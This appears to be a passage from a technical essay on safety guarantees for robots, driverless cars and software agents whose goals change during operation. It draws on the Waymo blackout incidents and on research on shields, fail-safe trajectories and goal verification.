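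The stationary cars obstructed people dealing with the emergency. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo that made an ambulance arrive 40 minutes late, and another Waymo that blocked a fire unit's route to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. It considers its records incomplete and says the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending the rides did not immediately clear the streets.

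The assumption that a remote worker would answer promptly failed here. It is reasonable when cars need help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes many of them ask at once. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. They can keep up with nine a minute, but if twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to be answered. Testing a single car would not reveal this problem. The cars also got in each other's way. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, freeing one robotaxi may require moving another first, which is difficult if the system treats each as independent.

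A second assumption was that a stationary car does little harm. If K excludes only collisions, a car waiting in an intersection can count as safe. If K also excludes blocking an ambulance, the car is safe there only if it can get out of the way without help. In that case, it should ask for confirmation before reaching a place where waiting would block the road.

Koopman's advice is still sound. Collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so a short wait for help after one is sensible. But the wait needs a time limit, and the car needs a second fallback for when nobody answers.

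Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In effect, this updates the environment model while the cars are running. It also removes some of the human checks that Waymo introduced as a precaution during early deployment, so the cars make more decisions without human confirmation.

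California has also changed its rules. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can declare an area off limits to driverless vehicles. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, and cars already inside must drive out. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. When such an order puts a car outside the allowed set, the car cannot use stopping as its fallback, because that would keep it in the forbidden area.

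Robotaxis have had similar problems since. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that several stalled in traffic lanes after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that tow trucks took hours to reach them through the congestion. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked intersections. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a car drove into a flooded road. Once a car has reached the water, neither stopping nor driving on is a reliable response.

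Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November because another storm was forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping is a much better fallback before a trip than during one, because a car in its depot is out of everyone's way.

### Halting halfway through a task

Software agents have the same problem when a task needs several steps. Suppose an agent moves $500 between accounts at two companies, using one call to withdraw the money and a second to deposit it. If the filter blocks the second call, or the receiving company's server is down, the agent halts and the money is in neither account. Stopping causes this harm, even though the agent has made no forbidden call.

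Databases avoid half-finished changes with transactions, which apply either all the steps of a change or none of them. An agent that works across two companies' systems usually has no transaction that covers both. To undo a withdrawal, for example, it has to make another call, and that call can fail too.

If the engineer counts missing money as harm, a half-finished transfer breaks the tool-call certificate's assumption that HALT leads to a safe end. In that state, permitting only HALT no longer reduces the risk to zero and may make the harm certain.

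Often the agent can order its steps so that it can stop safely after any of them. To move a file, it can make a copy, check the copy and only then delete the original, so at least one good copy always exists. If no such order exists, the filter has to check the whole sequence before it allows the first call, just as a car should not enter an intersection it may be unable to leave.

That check still depends on knowing what each call does. If a provider changes its delete command to erase files instead of moving them to a recycle bin, earlier logs no longer describe what the command does. An agent's environment may also extend further than its operators think. In several tests in 2026, agents acted on real systems.

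HALT also hands control to a human, so a fault in a shared service can create the same kind of queue as the power cut. If 1,000 agents halt at once and one person needs two minutes to handle each, the last agent waits more than 33 hours with its task half done.

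## Limiting which goals the outer loop may choose

One remedy is to let the outer loop choose only goals that already have a safety guarantee. Engineers set the list of goals in advance, and the outer loop picks which one the system pursues next.

### A list of verified tasks

The strictest limit is a finite list of goals. Suppose the dispatcher may send the car only to bays at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 m, and an engineer has proved the safety guarantee for each of these five tasks. The engineer must also check, for every permitted transition, that the next task can start wherever the previous one ends (the chaining condition).

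*Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes robot arms that build with LEGO bricks. The software stores tasks and transitions in one graph, where each node is a skill. An arrow leads from one skill to another only if the conditions that hold after the first imply the conditions the second requires. To plan a job, the software looks for a path along the arrows.

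A list of 20 tasks has up to 400 ordered pairs to check, including each task followed by itself. Checking pairs is enough here, though it was not for limits that clash, because each check covers every state in which the first task can end, however the system got there. A sequence of any length therefore works if each of its transitions does. An engineer can avoid most of this work by making every task start and end in the same small set of states. A robot arm that returns to one resting posture after each task needs 20 proofs, one for each task, instead of 400 checks, but returning takes time.

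Some transitions lead to dead ends. The car has no reverse gear, so once it parks at 100 m it can't reach any other bay. This is harmless for a car that can stay parked, but not for a system that has to keep moving. *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) gives a procedure that finds dead ends by repeatedly removing any region from which no verified controller is guaranteed to reach a remaining region. The system can keep moving among the regions that are left indefinitely. The paper also proves that adding verified controllers with several possible outcomes to a library of single-outcome ones never shrinks the certified set.

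Software agents also need the table of transitions. An agent's list of goals could include both "tidy a directory" and "mail a report" while the table omits the transition from the first to the second, because a deletion may still be on record when the agent starts mailing the report.

There is usually no formula for the states from which a learned skill can succeed. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) deals with this by training each skill from states in which the previous one ended successfully. It also compares how often each skill succeeds within the chain and on its own. This is good practice, but it tests only a sample of handovers and does not prove that they will all succeed. If the outer loop puts a skill after a different predecessor, the samples no longer match the states from which the skill starts.

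### One check for many goals

A list can't contain every point on a road. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, describe a system called SALT that checks a whole range of goals with one value function. They add the goal to the state as an extra coordinate that never changes during a task. With z for the goal, the recursion becomes

V(x, z) = max{ g(x, z), min{ l(x, z), V(x⁺, z) } }

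The functions g and l work as before, and the check accepts a goal if V(x, z) ≤ 0. The recursion has no minimum over actions because x⁺ is the state the robot's existing policy leads to. V therefore describes what this robot will do under that policy, and changing the policy requires a new V. Because V also takes the current state as an input, the check doesn't need a separate table of transitions.

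For a car with a good policy and enough time, the goal of stopping at z is acceptable if

p + v²/8 ≤ z ≤ 100

At p = 40 m and v = 20 m/s, this allows any stopping point from 90 m to 100 m.

SALT also replaces a refused goal with the acceptable goal most similar to the request. It works like a safety filter that changes the goal instead of the action. For example, it would replace the dispatcher's request for 80 m with 90 m, and a request for 120 m with 100 m. SALT tries every possible goal if there are only a few. For a continuous range, it samples 100 goals close to the request, keeps those that pass and returns the closest. If none passes, it doubles the variance of the samples and tries again, and if that keeps failing, it prompts the user for another goal.

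Jeong and colleagues tested SALT in two simulations. In the first, a vehicle had to drive through a narrow passage to a point chosen by the user. Its policy had learned from expert runs to only three points, so most requests were unfamiliar. In the second, a robot arm had to lift a red mug, a brown bowl or a red bowl. The table compares V's predictions with what the robot then did, as shares of all trials.

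| Prediction and outcome | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and the robot succeeded | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| Refused, and the robot would have failed | 39.5% | 14.6% |
| Accepted, but the robot failed | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Refused, but the robot would have succeeded | 3.7% | 12.8% |

The third row understates the failure rate because it counts refused goals in the total. The robot failed on 2.3% of accepted goals in navigation and 17% in manipulation. Nearly half of the refusals in manipulation were unnecessary. The manipulation trials all started near the boundary between acceptance and refusal, where errors are likely to be most common, so error rates should be lower elsewhere.

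In navigation, SALT missed failures in 4.4% of trials, against 19.8% for a monitor that raises an alarm when five copies of the policy disagree. In manipulation, the disagreement monitor missed failures in 5.3% of trials, against 12.3% for SALT, but it raised needless alarms in a third of trials. An operator who cares mainly about missed failures might prefer the disagreement monitor for manipulation.

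A replacement goal also has to serve the user's purpose. Jeong and colleagues asked 20 people which objects they would accept instead of the one requested, for drinking soup or for sorting a kitchen by colour. When SALT used a language model or a model trained on preferences to measure similarity, its final choice was acceptable 70% to 100% of the time, including cases in which the original goal was safe. A simpler comparison of word meanings did far worse for some requests. But 35% of the people who wanted the red mug for soup would accept neither of the other objects. SALT lets the user decide whether to accept a replacement, whereas a dispatcher program that accepts every suggestion could send the car to 90 m when its passenger is waiting at 80 m.

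### Goals that follow a rule

Sometimes the outer loop makes up new goals, but by a rule that engineers know in advance. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, study such sequences under the name inductive reach-avoid tasks. The definition starts with a base task, which has a target G₀, a distribution of starting states η₀ and a set of unsafe states X. One function turns each target into the next, and another does the same for the starting states:

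Gᵢ₊₁ = update_goal(Gᵢ), ηᵢ₊₁ = update_init(ηᵢ)

The unsafe set X stays the same for every task because it represents things like physical obstacles. All targets and starting states must lie outside X.

The car's first target could be to stop between 10 m and 15 m, with each later target 10 m further on. The sequence has to end at the ninth target, which runs from 90 m to 95 m, because the tenth would run from 100 m to 105 m, beyond the line.

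Subramanian and colleagues then define a certificate C(s, i), a number for each state s and task i that measures the progress still to be made. It has to meet four conditions on a set of demonstration runs:

- C is zero or more at every safe state along a run.
- Until the run reaches its target, C falls by more than some fixed amount εᵢ at each step.
- C is higher at the end of one task than at the start of the next.
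- C is negative at every unsafe state.

These conditions imply that each demonstration run succeeds. If C starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step, the run must reach its target within 20 steps, because C would otherwise drop below zero. The run can't pass through an unsafe state on the way, because C is negative in unsafe states.

The third condition also limits how long the sequence can be. If each task lasts 20 steps and C falls by at least 0.05 per step, each task lowers C by at least 1, so a certificate that starts at 10 allows at most ten tasks. The sequence can be endless only if the decreases in C shrink towards zero, much like the allowances in a lifetime risk budget.

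The theorem covers only the demonstration runs. For other tasks, Subramanian and colleagues run the agent and count the states at which it violates the conditions. The resulting score measures how well the agent generalises and is useful for comparing agents, but it does not guarantee that any of them is safe.

They tested ten learning algorithms on simulated cars and robot arms. The agents trained on the first four or five tasks in each sequence and then attempted the next six or fifteen. In every experiment, algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. This correlation is partly due to the scoring in tasks with obstacles, where a collision fails the task and every step after it counts as a violation.

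The results with obstacles matter more for an outer loop. Most algorithms did badly on tasks with obstacles, and some runs violated the conditions at more than 90% of their states. Even though the rule was simple and the obstacle never moved, success on the first few tasks poorly predicted success on the next ones.

With a known model, an engineer can do better by proving that the car can get from one task to the next. A car standing in one bay can drive 5 to 15 m and stop in the next without passing it. The same argument applies to every bay, so one proof covers all nine. The proof assumes that the line stays at 100 m, so limiting the goals gives no protection if the outer loop can also move the line.

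### Searching for goals finds the errors

A learned check such as SALT's makes some mistakes. If such a check wrongly accepted 1% of randomly drawn goals, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over 200 independent goals would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

An outer loop that searches for good goals can choose unsafe ones far more often than one that picks at random. Suppose the safe limit for the car's stopping point is 100 m, but the checker accepts anything up to 101 m. If the dispatcher draws one goal at random between 0 and 101 m, the chance that the goal lies beyond the limit is just under 1%. If it draws 200 and picks the furthest, to get the car as far along as possible, the chance is about 86%. A dispatcher that searches the whole range picks 101 m every time, though the checker is equally accurate in all three cases.

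In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove that accuracy at random points does not limit the failure rate at selected ones. Their example is a square of possible decisions with a learned constraint whose error grows from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A safety margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points. But the optimiser always picks a corner of the permitted region, and the error is 1 at the right-hand corner. The failure rate can be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how often the objective favours that corner.

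They found the same effect in simulations of a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. Without a margin, 37% to 51% of the optimiser's decisions broke the true limit. With a margin that held at about 90% of random points, 35% to 49% still broke it. In a further test, the margin held at only 17% of the selected decisions in the worst run. In almost every run, it held more often at random points equally close to the boundary, so the search itself caused much of the loss.

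The same thing can happen when an agent proposes its own subgoals. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied a game in which an agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and can't put either down. About 3% of the subgoals that its generator proposed did not exist in the game, and about 5% were no longer reachable, such as being without the sword after picking it up. One of the planners looks for the shortest sequence of subgoals, and an impossible subgoal can look like a shortcut. Some planners estimated whether a subgoal was reachable, but they were trained only on states the agent had visited, which included few examples of impossible subgoals. Plans that relied on impossible subgoals became less common when a separate evaluator was trained on the generator's proposals as well as on visited states.

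Thind and colleagues' remedy is similar. They run the search on a sample of objectives, check each selected decision in a simulator, and certify the margin only if few enough fail. For a target failure rate of 12%, at most 19 of 300 decisions may fail. They retested 22 certified margins on new objectives, and the highest failure rate was 5%. The eight rejected margins they retested had failure rates of 13% to 20%.

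For an outer loop, this means testing the checker on the goals the loop actually picks. The result holds only for the search method and mix of objectives used in the test. If the outer loop learns to search better, or an operator replaces its model, someone has to repeat the test. Thind and colleagues used 1,500 simulator runs to choose the shape of one margin and another 300 to certify it.

Reweighting the random test data would take fewer resources. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that an agent chooses its own policy and so can calculate how much more likely each outcome is under that policy than under a trusted one. This could work for an outer loop that picks goals at random with known probabilities. Thind and colleagues prove that reweighting fails when the search lands exactly on the boundary of the accepted region. Random draws almost never land there, so there are no data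 to reweight.

### What the restriction costs

The outer loop can safely choose goals if the guarantee covers the worst case. It can search a finite list however extensively, because an engineer has proved that every entry and every transition between entries is safe. The certificate for tool calls also covers the worst case, since it bounds the risk from the most harmful sequence of permitted actions.

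Limiting which goals the outer loop may choose also rules out many that the system could have achieved safely. In Baheri and Wei's file system, a filter that allowed only actions seen at least ten times in the logs blocked 80.2% of the state-action pairs, while their own filter blocked 4.2%. A competent agent completed its usual task 99% of the time with either filter, because that task needed only a few familiar actions. The stricter filter would matter once the outer loop chose a new goal that needed less familiar actions.

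A safe set can be much larger if it is allowed to include a few unsafe states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, computed a safe set for three vehicles that must not collide. Allowing 26 unsafe states in 100,000, instead of one, made the set about 45% larger. This trade-off is good if the vehicles' starting states are random, but worse if an outer loop chooses them, because its search could settle on the unsafe states.

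Stricter margins also reduce performance. When Thind and colleagues raised the intended coverage from 90% to 99%, one type of learned model became reliable at the selected decisions, but the objective values were 20% to 26% worse. Another type still fell short of its target.

A list seems the better choice for a dispatcher with five bays, which loses little by being limited to one. It suits a personal agent much less, because much of that agent's value comes from finding useful tasks that nobody has listed.

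## Recomputing the safety check before each new task

An outer loop that sets its own tasks needs a safety proof for each task when it chooses that task. Until the proof is ready, the system can keep following its old specification, which has already been proved safe. It switches to the new specification only if the new proof covers the state the system will be in when the proof has been computed.

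### A check that takes two seconds

At p = 60 m and v = 8 m/s, the car needs 8 m to stop. The dispatcher moves the line from 100 m to 80 m. An instant check accepts this change because the car can stop at 68 m. If the check takes two seconds, the car travels another 16 m under the old line before the check finishes. It is then at 76 m and cannot stop before 84 m, which is past the new line.

The check therefore has to start from the predicted state. For a car that holds its speed during a computation of τ seconds, the condition is

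p + vτ + v²/8 ≤ 80

With τ = 2, a car at 60 m can accept the new line at speeds up to about 7 m/s. This works only if the car holds its speed or slows down. The old filter doesn't ensure that, since it lets the car accelerate as long as it can stop by 100 m.

Slowing down during the wait helps a lot. If the car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², then after two seconds it is at 74 m, moving at 6 m/s, and can stop at 78.5 m. A simple formula shows that this is enough for the car. But when the safe set takes two seconds to compute, nobody knows how much braking is enough until the computation finishes. The cautious choice is to start the fallback immediately and cancel it if the check passes.

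*CSF* (2026), a safety filter for software that generates motion, builds the delay into the plan. When a rule change makes a later part of the motion unsafe, the filter keeps the next few frames unchanged as a buffer, then blends in a safe continuation. The buffer frames still follow the old plan, so they may violate a new rule that applies immediately.

If the check fails, the car keeps the line at 100 m, which it can still stay behind, but this does not help it avoid a real obstacle at 80 m.

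### Fail-safe trajectories on the road

Road vehicles face a version of this problem many times a second, because the traffic around them keeps changing. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff add a verification layer to an ordinary motion planner. The planner proposes a trajectory that avoids other road users if they behave as is most likely. The layer then computes everywhere those road users could go without breaking the traffic rules. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still avoid all these places, and appends a fail-safe trajectory there. On this trajectory, the car brakes or swerves and ends in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

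The car may execute a trajectory only if it has passed this check. The proof that the car stays safe is an induction over planning cycles:

- At the start, the car is standing still. If its first plan fails the check, it stays where it is.
- In any later cycle, the car is already following a verified trajectory. If the next plan passes, the car switches to it. If not, the car continues on the old trajectory, which still has its fail-safe ending ahead.

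Here, a check that doesn't finish in time has the same result as a plan that fails the check, so a late check doesn't make the car unsafe.

Response time also appears in their formula for the safe distance to a vehicle ahead. For a car at speed v behind a vehicle at speed w that can brake at least as hard, the distance is

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ

where a and b are the two vehicles' braking limits and δ is the car's reaction time. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, the middle term disappears. A car at 8 m/s with a = 4 m/s² and a two-second delay then needs 8 + 16 = 24 m, which is the distance from 60 m to 84 m in the dispatcher example.

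Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7-series, including with random steering and acceleration commands instead of a sensible plan. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied such a layer to critical situations recorded in city traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other traffic. *SanDRA* (2025) combined such a fallback with a language model that chooses the driving manoeuvres. The system computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, so the car always has one available.

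The car is guaranteed not to cause an accident while others obey the traffic rules. This guarantee carries over from one cycle to the next because the prediction already includes everything the other vehicles may legally do, so new observations of law-abiding traffic can only rule possibilities out. But the old prediction did not include a dispatcher's new line at 80 m, so the old trajectory, though still safe for the line at 100 m, has not been shown to be safe for the new one.

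### One shield for each limit

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) build a safety filter, or shield, for limits that change while the system runs. They start with a list of elementary limits, any combination of which may apply. They prepare one shield per limit in advance and combine these at run time, which avoids preparing for every combination or computing each new shield from scratch.

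In the offline phase, the program makes a table for each limit. For each state, the table lists all the actions that keep the system within the limit forever, whatever the disturbances. It omits states with no such action. At run time, the program keeps only the actions that appear in the tables of all the limits currently in force.

This intersection can contain dead ends. For example, the robot at the T-junction may neither enter a branch nor block the junction. Waiting, turning left and turning right are each missing from one of its three tables, so it has no allowed action.

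The program therefore deletes the junction, and then every action that could take the robot there. This may leave other states with no actions, such as those where the robot is too close and moving too fast to stop. The program deletes these too, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states are those from which the robot can still stop in the corridor.

The program can start from the intersection without losing any solutions. Corsi and colleagues prove that a controller that never gets stuck is safe for both limits exactly when it uses only actions from the intersection. Ignoring all other actions makes each pass faster and reduces the number of passes.

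To make the tables finite, the program divides the states into grid cells and overestimates the set of states each action can lead to. The resulting shield is safe but may block harmless actions, and the program may fail to find a shield even when one exists. A finer grid reduces these errors but takes longer to compute.

#### When the new shield may take over

Corsi and colleagues apply the method to a robot in unknown terrain that can see obstacles only within a square around itself. Its limits change whenever it moves, because new obstacles come into view, and one of these obstacles could already be too close to avoid.

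To prevent this, the shield treats everything outside the square as an obstacle. It allows only actions that leave the robot able to stay inside the area it can see forever. A car that followed this rule would have to be able to stop within the distance it could see. It could drive at up to 20 m/s if it could see 50 m ahead, but only 12 m/s if fog cut that distance to 18 m.

After each step, the program computes a shield for the new view and checks whether it covers the robot's current state. Sometimes it doesn't, because a newly visible obstacle leaves too little room to manoeuvre inside the new square. The robot then keeps using the old shield, which still has a safe action for it, and the program tries again after the next step.

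If all obstacles are stationary, the theorem guarantees that every action this procedure allows leads to a safe state, where the robot will have another safe action whatever comes into view. The old shield relies on an earlier picture of the surroundings. If a cart has since rolled into a space that was free in that picture, the shield may let the robot hit it.

Like the cart, a dispatcher's new line closes a stretch of road that the old shield counts as free. To get the same guarantee, the car would have to treat as already closed every stretch that the dispatcher might close. If the dispatcher may close anything beyond 80 m, the car must always be able to stop by 80 m, even while the official line is at 100 m.

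#### Minutes offline, seconds online

The robot in the tests has three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. Corsi and colleagues ran the offline phase with three grids on a personal computer.

| Grid spacing (position, position, heading) | Building the model | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
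| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Even the coarsest grid divides the visible square into 400 cells. Each cell may contain an obstacle, so preparing for every combination would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

Across 70 random navigation problems, combining the shields at run time took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times faster than computing each shield from scratch, with the largest speedup on the finest grid. The robot never hit anything, as expected from the theorem, but it sometimes got stuck.

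These times are still long for a moving robot. The simulated robot takes a step every 0.1 seconds, and the theorem assumes that the new shield is ready instantly. A real robot would have to wait, or take several steps under the old shield and then check the new one against the state it has reached.

The method also needs a complete list of limits in advance. This robot's list is complete because an obstacle can only occupy one or more of the visible cells. If the outer loop adds a new kind of limit, such as a maximum noise level near a hospital bed, it has to wait for another offline phase, which may take minutes.

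### Checking one trajectory

In the gatekeeper method, a robot commits to a new path only together with a verified fallback. This takes much less computation than a shield because gatekeeper checks only from the state the system is in at the handover, while a shield covers every state it might be in. Gatekeeper tries different times for switching from the planner's path to the fallback, and commits to the latest one that passes the check.

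For the car at 60 m and 8 m/s with a new line at 80 m, the longest safe switching time is 1.5 seconds. The car would drive on to 72 m, brake, and stop at 80 m. If the check takes 10 milliseconds, the car travels only 8 cm in that time.

In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues found gatekeeper about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control. They also used it on real quadcopters that mapped an unknown environment in flight, and it corrected a human pilot's commands to avoid collisions. A follow-up, *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025), applies the method to vehicles that must avoid several danger zones at once. Filters based on barrier functions are difficult to use in such cases because it is hard to find one function that accounts for all the constraints and the vehicle's limited controls.

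The proof assumes that if a state counts as safe for some future moment, new information will never make it unsafe for that moment. The drone that traces a wildfire meets this condition by assuming that the fire spreads at its maximum rate, so later measurements can never show more fire than it allowed for. A line that the dispatcher invents breaks the assumption. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that some robots and environments may have no suitable fallback.

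#### Safe in the pocket

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with two other filters that rely on a known fallback. Model predictive shielding simulates following the planner's command for one more update interval and then switching to the fallback. If this sequence fails the safety check, the filter starts the fallback immediately. Backup control barrier functions change the planner's command as little as possible to keep the system in states from which starting the fallback immediately would work.

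Both can intervene when driving on would be safe. Suppose the car must not stop on a level crossing between 40 m and 60 m. At 27.5 m and 10 m/s, it can just stop at 40 m. A model predictive shield with an update interval of 0.1 seconds computes that braking one interval later would leave the car standing at 41 m, so it brakes now. The car can never cross, because the same check fails when it tries to start again from 40 m. Gatekeeper also checks later switching times, and finds that if the car drives on for two seconds and then brakes, it stops at 60 m, on the far side.

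Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the planner's command in every state where model predictive shielding does, because gatekeeper's search includes the single switching time that model predictive shielding tests. They prove a similar result for backup barrier functions, except at the edge of the region where that filter leaves the command unchanged.

In their hallway test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal at the end of a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to drive into a side pocket and wait. With either of the other two filters, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket during the first pass, then drove to the goal.

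In a second test, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and its fallback was to change to another lane. The table gives averages over five runs of each test.

| Test | Filter | Planner's command left unchanged | Goal reached | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms |
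| Motorway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.9 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.6 ms |
| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.6 ms |

Testing all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 ms without changing what the robot did.

The hallway was a favourable test for gatekeeper because the obstacle repeated the same run. Gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds ahead and allowed another 12 seconds for the fallback, so it had to predict the obstacle's motion for up to 22 seconds, which is much harder with pedestrians. Kim and colleagues note that with a short search horizon, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. At the level crossing, a one-second horizon would leave the car waiting at 40 m too.

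### Learned navigation with a deadline

Gatekeeper keeps the planner's goal and cuts the trip short if necessary. RusTReach, the system presented in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, 2025), changes the goal instead. Its planner lays out waypoints, and a learned policy steers a quadcopter towards whatever point it is given. Every 0.1 seconds, the system chooses a new subgoal for the policy from five candidates on the line between two waypoints.

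The system tries the candidate closest to the next waypoint first. For each candidate, it estimates all the states the quadcopter could reach in the next second if the policy steered towards that point. These states form a sequence of boxes, and it picks the first candidate whose boxes touch no obstacle.

The program has 100 milliseconds to choose a subgoal, so it gives each candidate an equal share of that time. It first computes large, rough boxes with a coarse time step. If it has time left, it halves the step and computes tighter ones. Running out of time can make it reject a harmless subgoal, but a rough result is always available.

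Potteiger and colleagues used a small embedded computer to run 1,000 simulated trips through a neighbourhood that the policy had not seen in training. They counted a collision, a timeout or a moment with no safe subgoal as a failure.

| Method | Failures, fixed obstacles | Failures, moving obstacles | Mean trip time, fixed / moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer straight to each waypoint | 33.8% | 57.0% | 13.5 s / 12.9 s |
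| Earlier method with a learned monitor | 0.4% | 16.3% | 30.5 s / 40.2 s |
| RusTReach | 0.0% | 6.6% | 18.0 s / 19.7 s |

RusTReach took 8 to 11 milliseconds on average to choose a subgoal and missed no deadlines, which is impressive for a quadcopter model with 12 state variables. However, its safety check is weaker than a proof. To save time, the program computes the policy's command only at the centre of each box, although the policy might act differently near the edge. The check also looks just one second ahead and does not require the quadcopter to end in a state where it can stay safe. Like any check with a fixed lookahead, it can therefore miss dangers that arise later, which may explain some of the failures with moving obstacles.

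If all five candidates fail, the system has no fallback of its own. Potteiger and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable and leave it to outside intervention.

### How the cost grows

These methods differ greatly in computing time, mainly because of how many states they cover. A grid with 20 steps per variable has 400 cells for the car's two variables, 8,000 for three variables and 64 million for six. For the quadcopter's 12 variables, it would have about 4 × 10¹⁵. Refining the grid also increases computing time. Corsi and colleagues' finest grid has about four times as many cells as their coarsest, and its offline phase took about six times as long.

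Gatekeeper could check a trajectory for a motorway car with eight state variables in under 4 milliseconds because simulating one trajectory needs no grid. The result applies only to that trajectory and that fallback, so the system has to repeat the check for every new plan. A safe set takes much longer to compute but then covers every planner and every state inside it.

One compromise is to do the slow computation in advance, in a form that doesn't depend on the limits. *Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems* (Siriya, Chen and Pu, 2024) computes how far a vehicle can stray, under the worst disturbances, from a simplified model of itself that it is trying to follow. At run time, a fast planner steers the simplified model and keeps it at least this far from every obstacle. If the car could stray by at most 3 m, the planner would treat a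 new line at 80 m as a line at 77 m, and the value function would not need to be recomputed.

Siriya and colleagues tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that discovered obstacles while waves pushed it around. Each added variable still greatly increases the offline computation, and the guarantee assumes an exact value function, which a grid only approximates.

The workload can also vary from moment to moment. Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that it depends heavily on how many road users are nearby. Their method starts with a rough model that quickly gives a cautious verdict, then refines the model if time remains. A car in heavy traffic may therefore reject more plans, but it still gets its verdicts on time.

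In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues spread the safety checks over the system's lifetime. They start with a simple controller and a small region in which they have proved it safe. When a second, unverified controller chooses an action that would leave this region, the simple controller takes over while the program checks whether the simple controller would also be safe in the states outside. If so, the program adds those states to the region and lets the unverified controller enter them next time. The program can also run these checks in the background.

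This is efficient for a system that does similar things every day under one specification. But if the outer loop tightens a limit, the proofs for both the original region and the added states no longer hold, and the program has to start again.

### When no proof arrives in time

A system that keeps its last verified plan is safe for as long as that plan lasts, but the plan usually ends in a stop. If no later check succeeds, the car follows its fail-safe trajectory to a standstill and can set off again once a new plan passes the check.

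An outer loop that sends orders too quickly can cause this by itself. Suppose the check takes two seconds, the dispatcher sends a new order every second, and each order cancels the check of the previous one. No check ever finishes, so the car follows its old plan to the end and stops, even if every order was safe. The simplest solution is to finish each check before looking at another order. The car then skips some orders but keeps moving.

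More time doesn't help if the environment no longer meets the assumptions behind the proof. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that states its assumptions about the environment explicitly and detects when they fail. It then repairs the specification with a logic-based learning method and computes a new shield. The repair weakens the specification only when necessary, so that the system can still complete its task. But if the specification is weakened, the new shield may allow something the old one forbade.

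## Checking the plans of language-model agents task by task

A language-model agent's task usually arrives as a sentence such as "cancel my reservation and refund me". Before a program can check such a task, someone has to write down what each tool does, which rules apply and what the agent plans to do, in a form the program can analyze. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does this for each new request.

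In conversations with simulated airline customers, Soteria's planner took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model. Unlike a moving car's position, a reservation usually doesn't change in that time.

### From a rulebook to a checked plan

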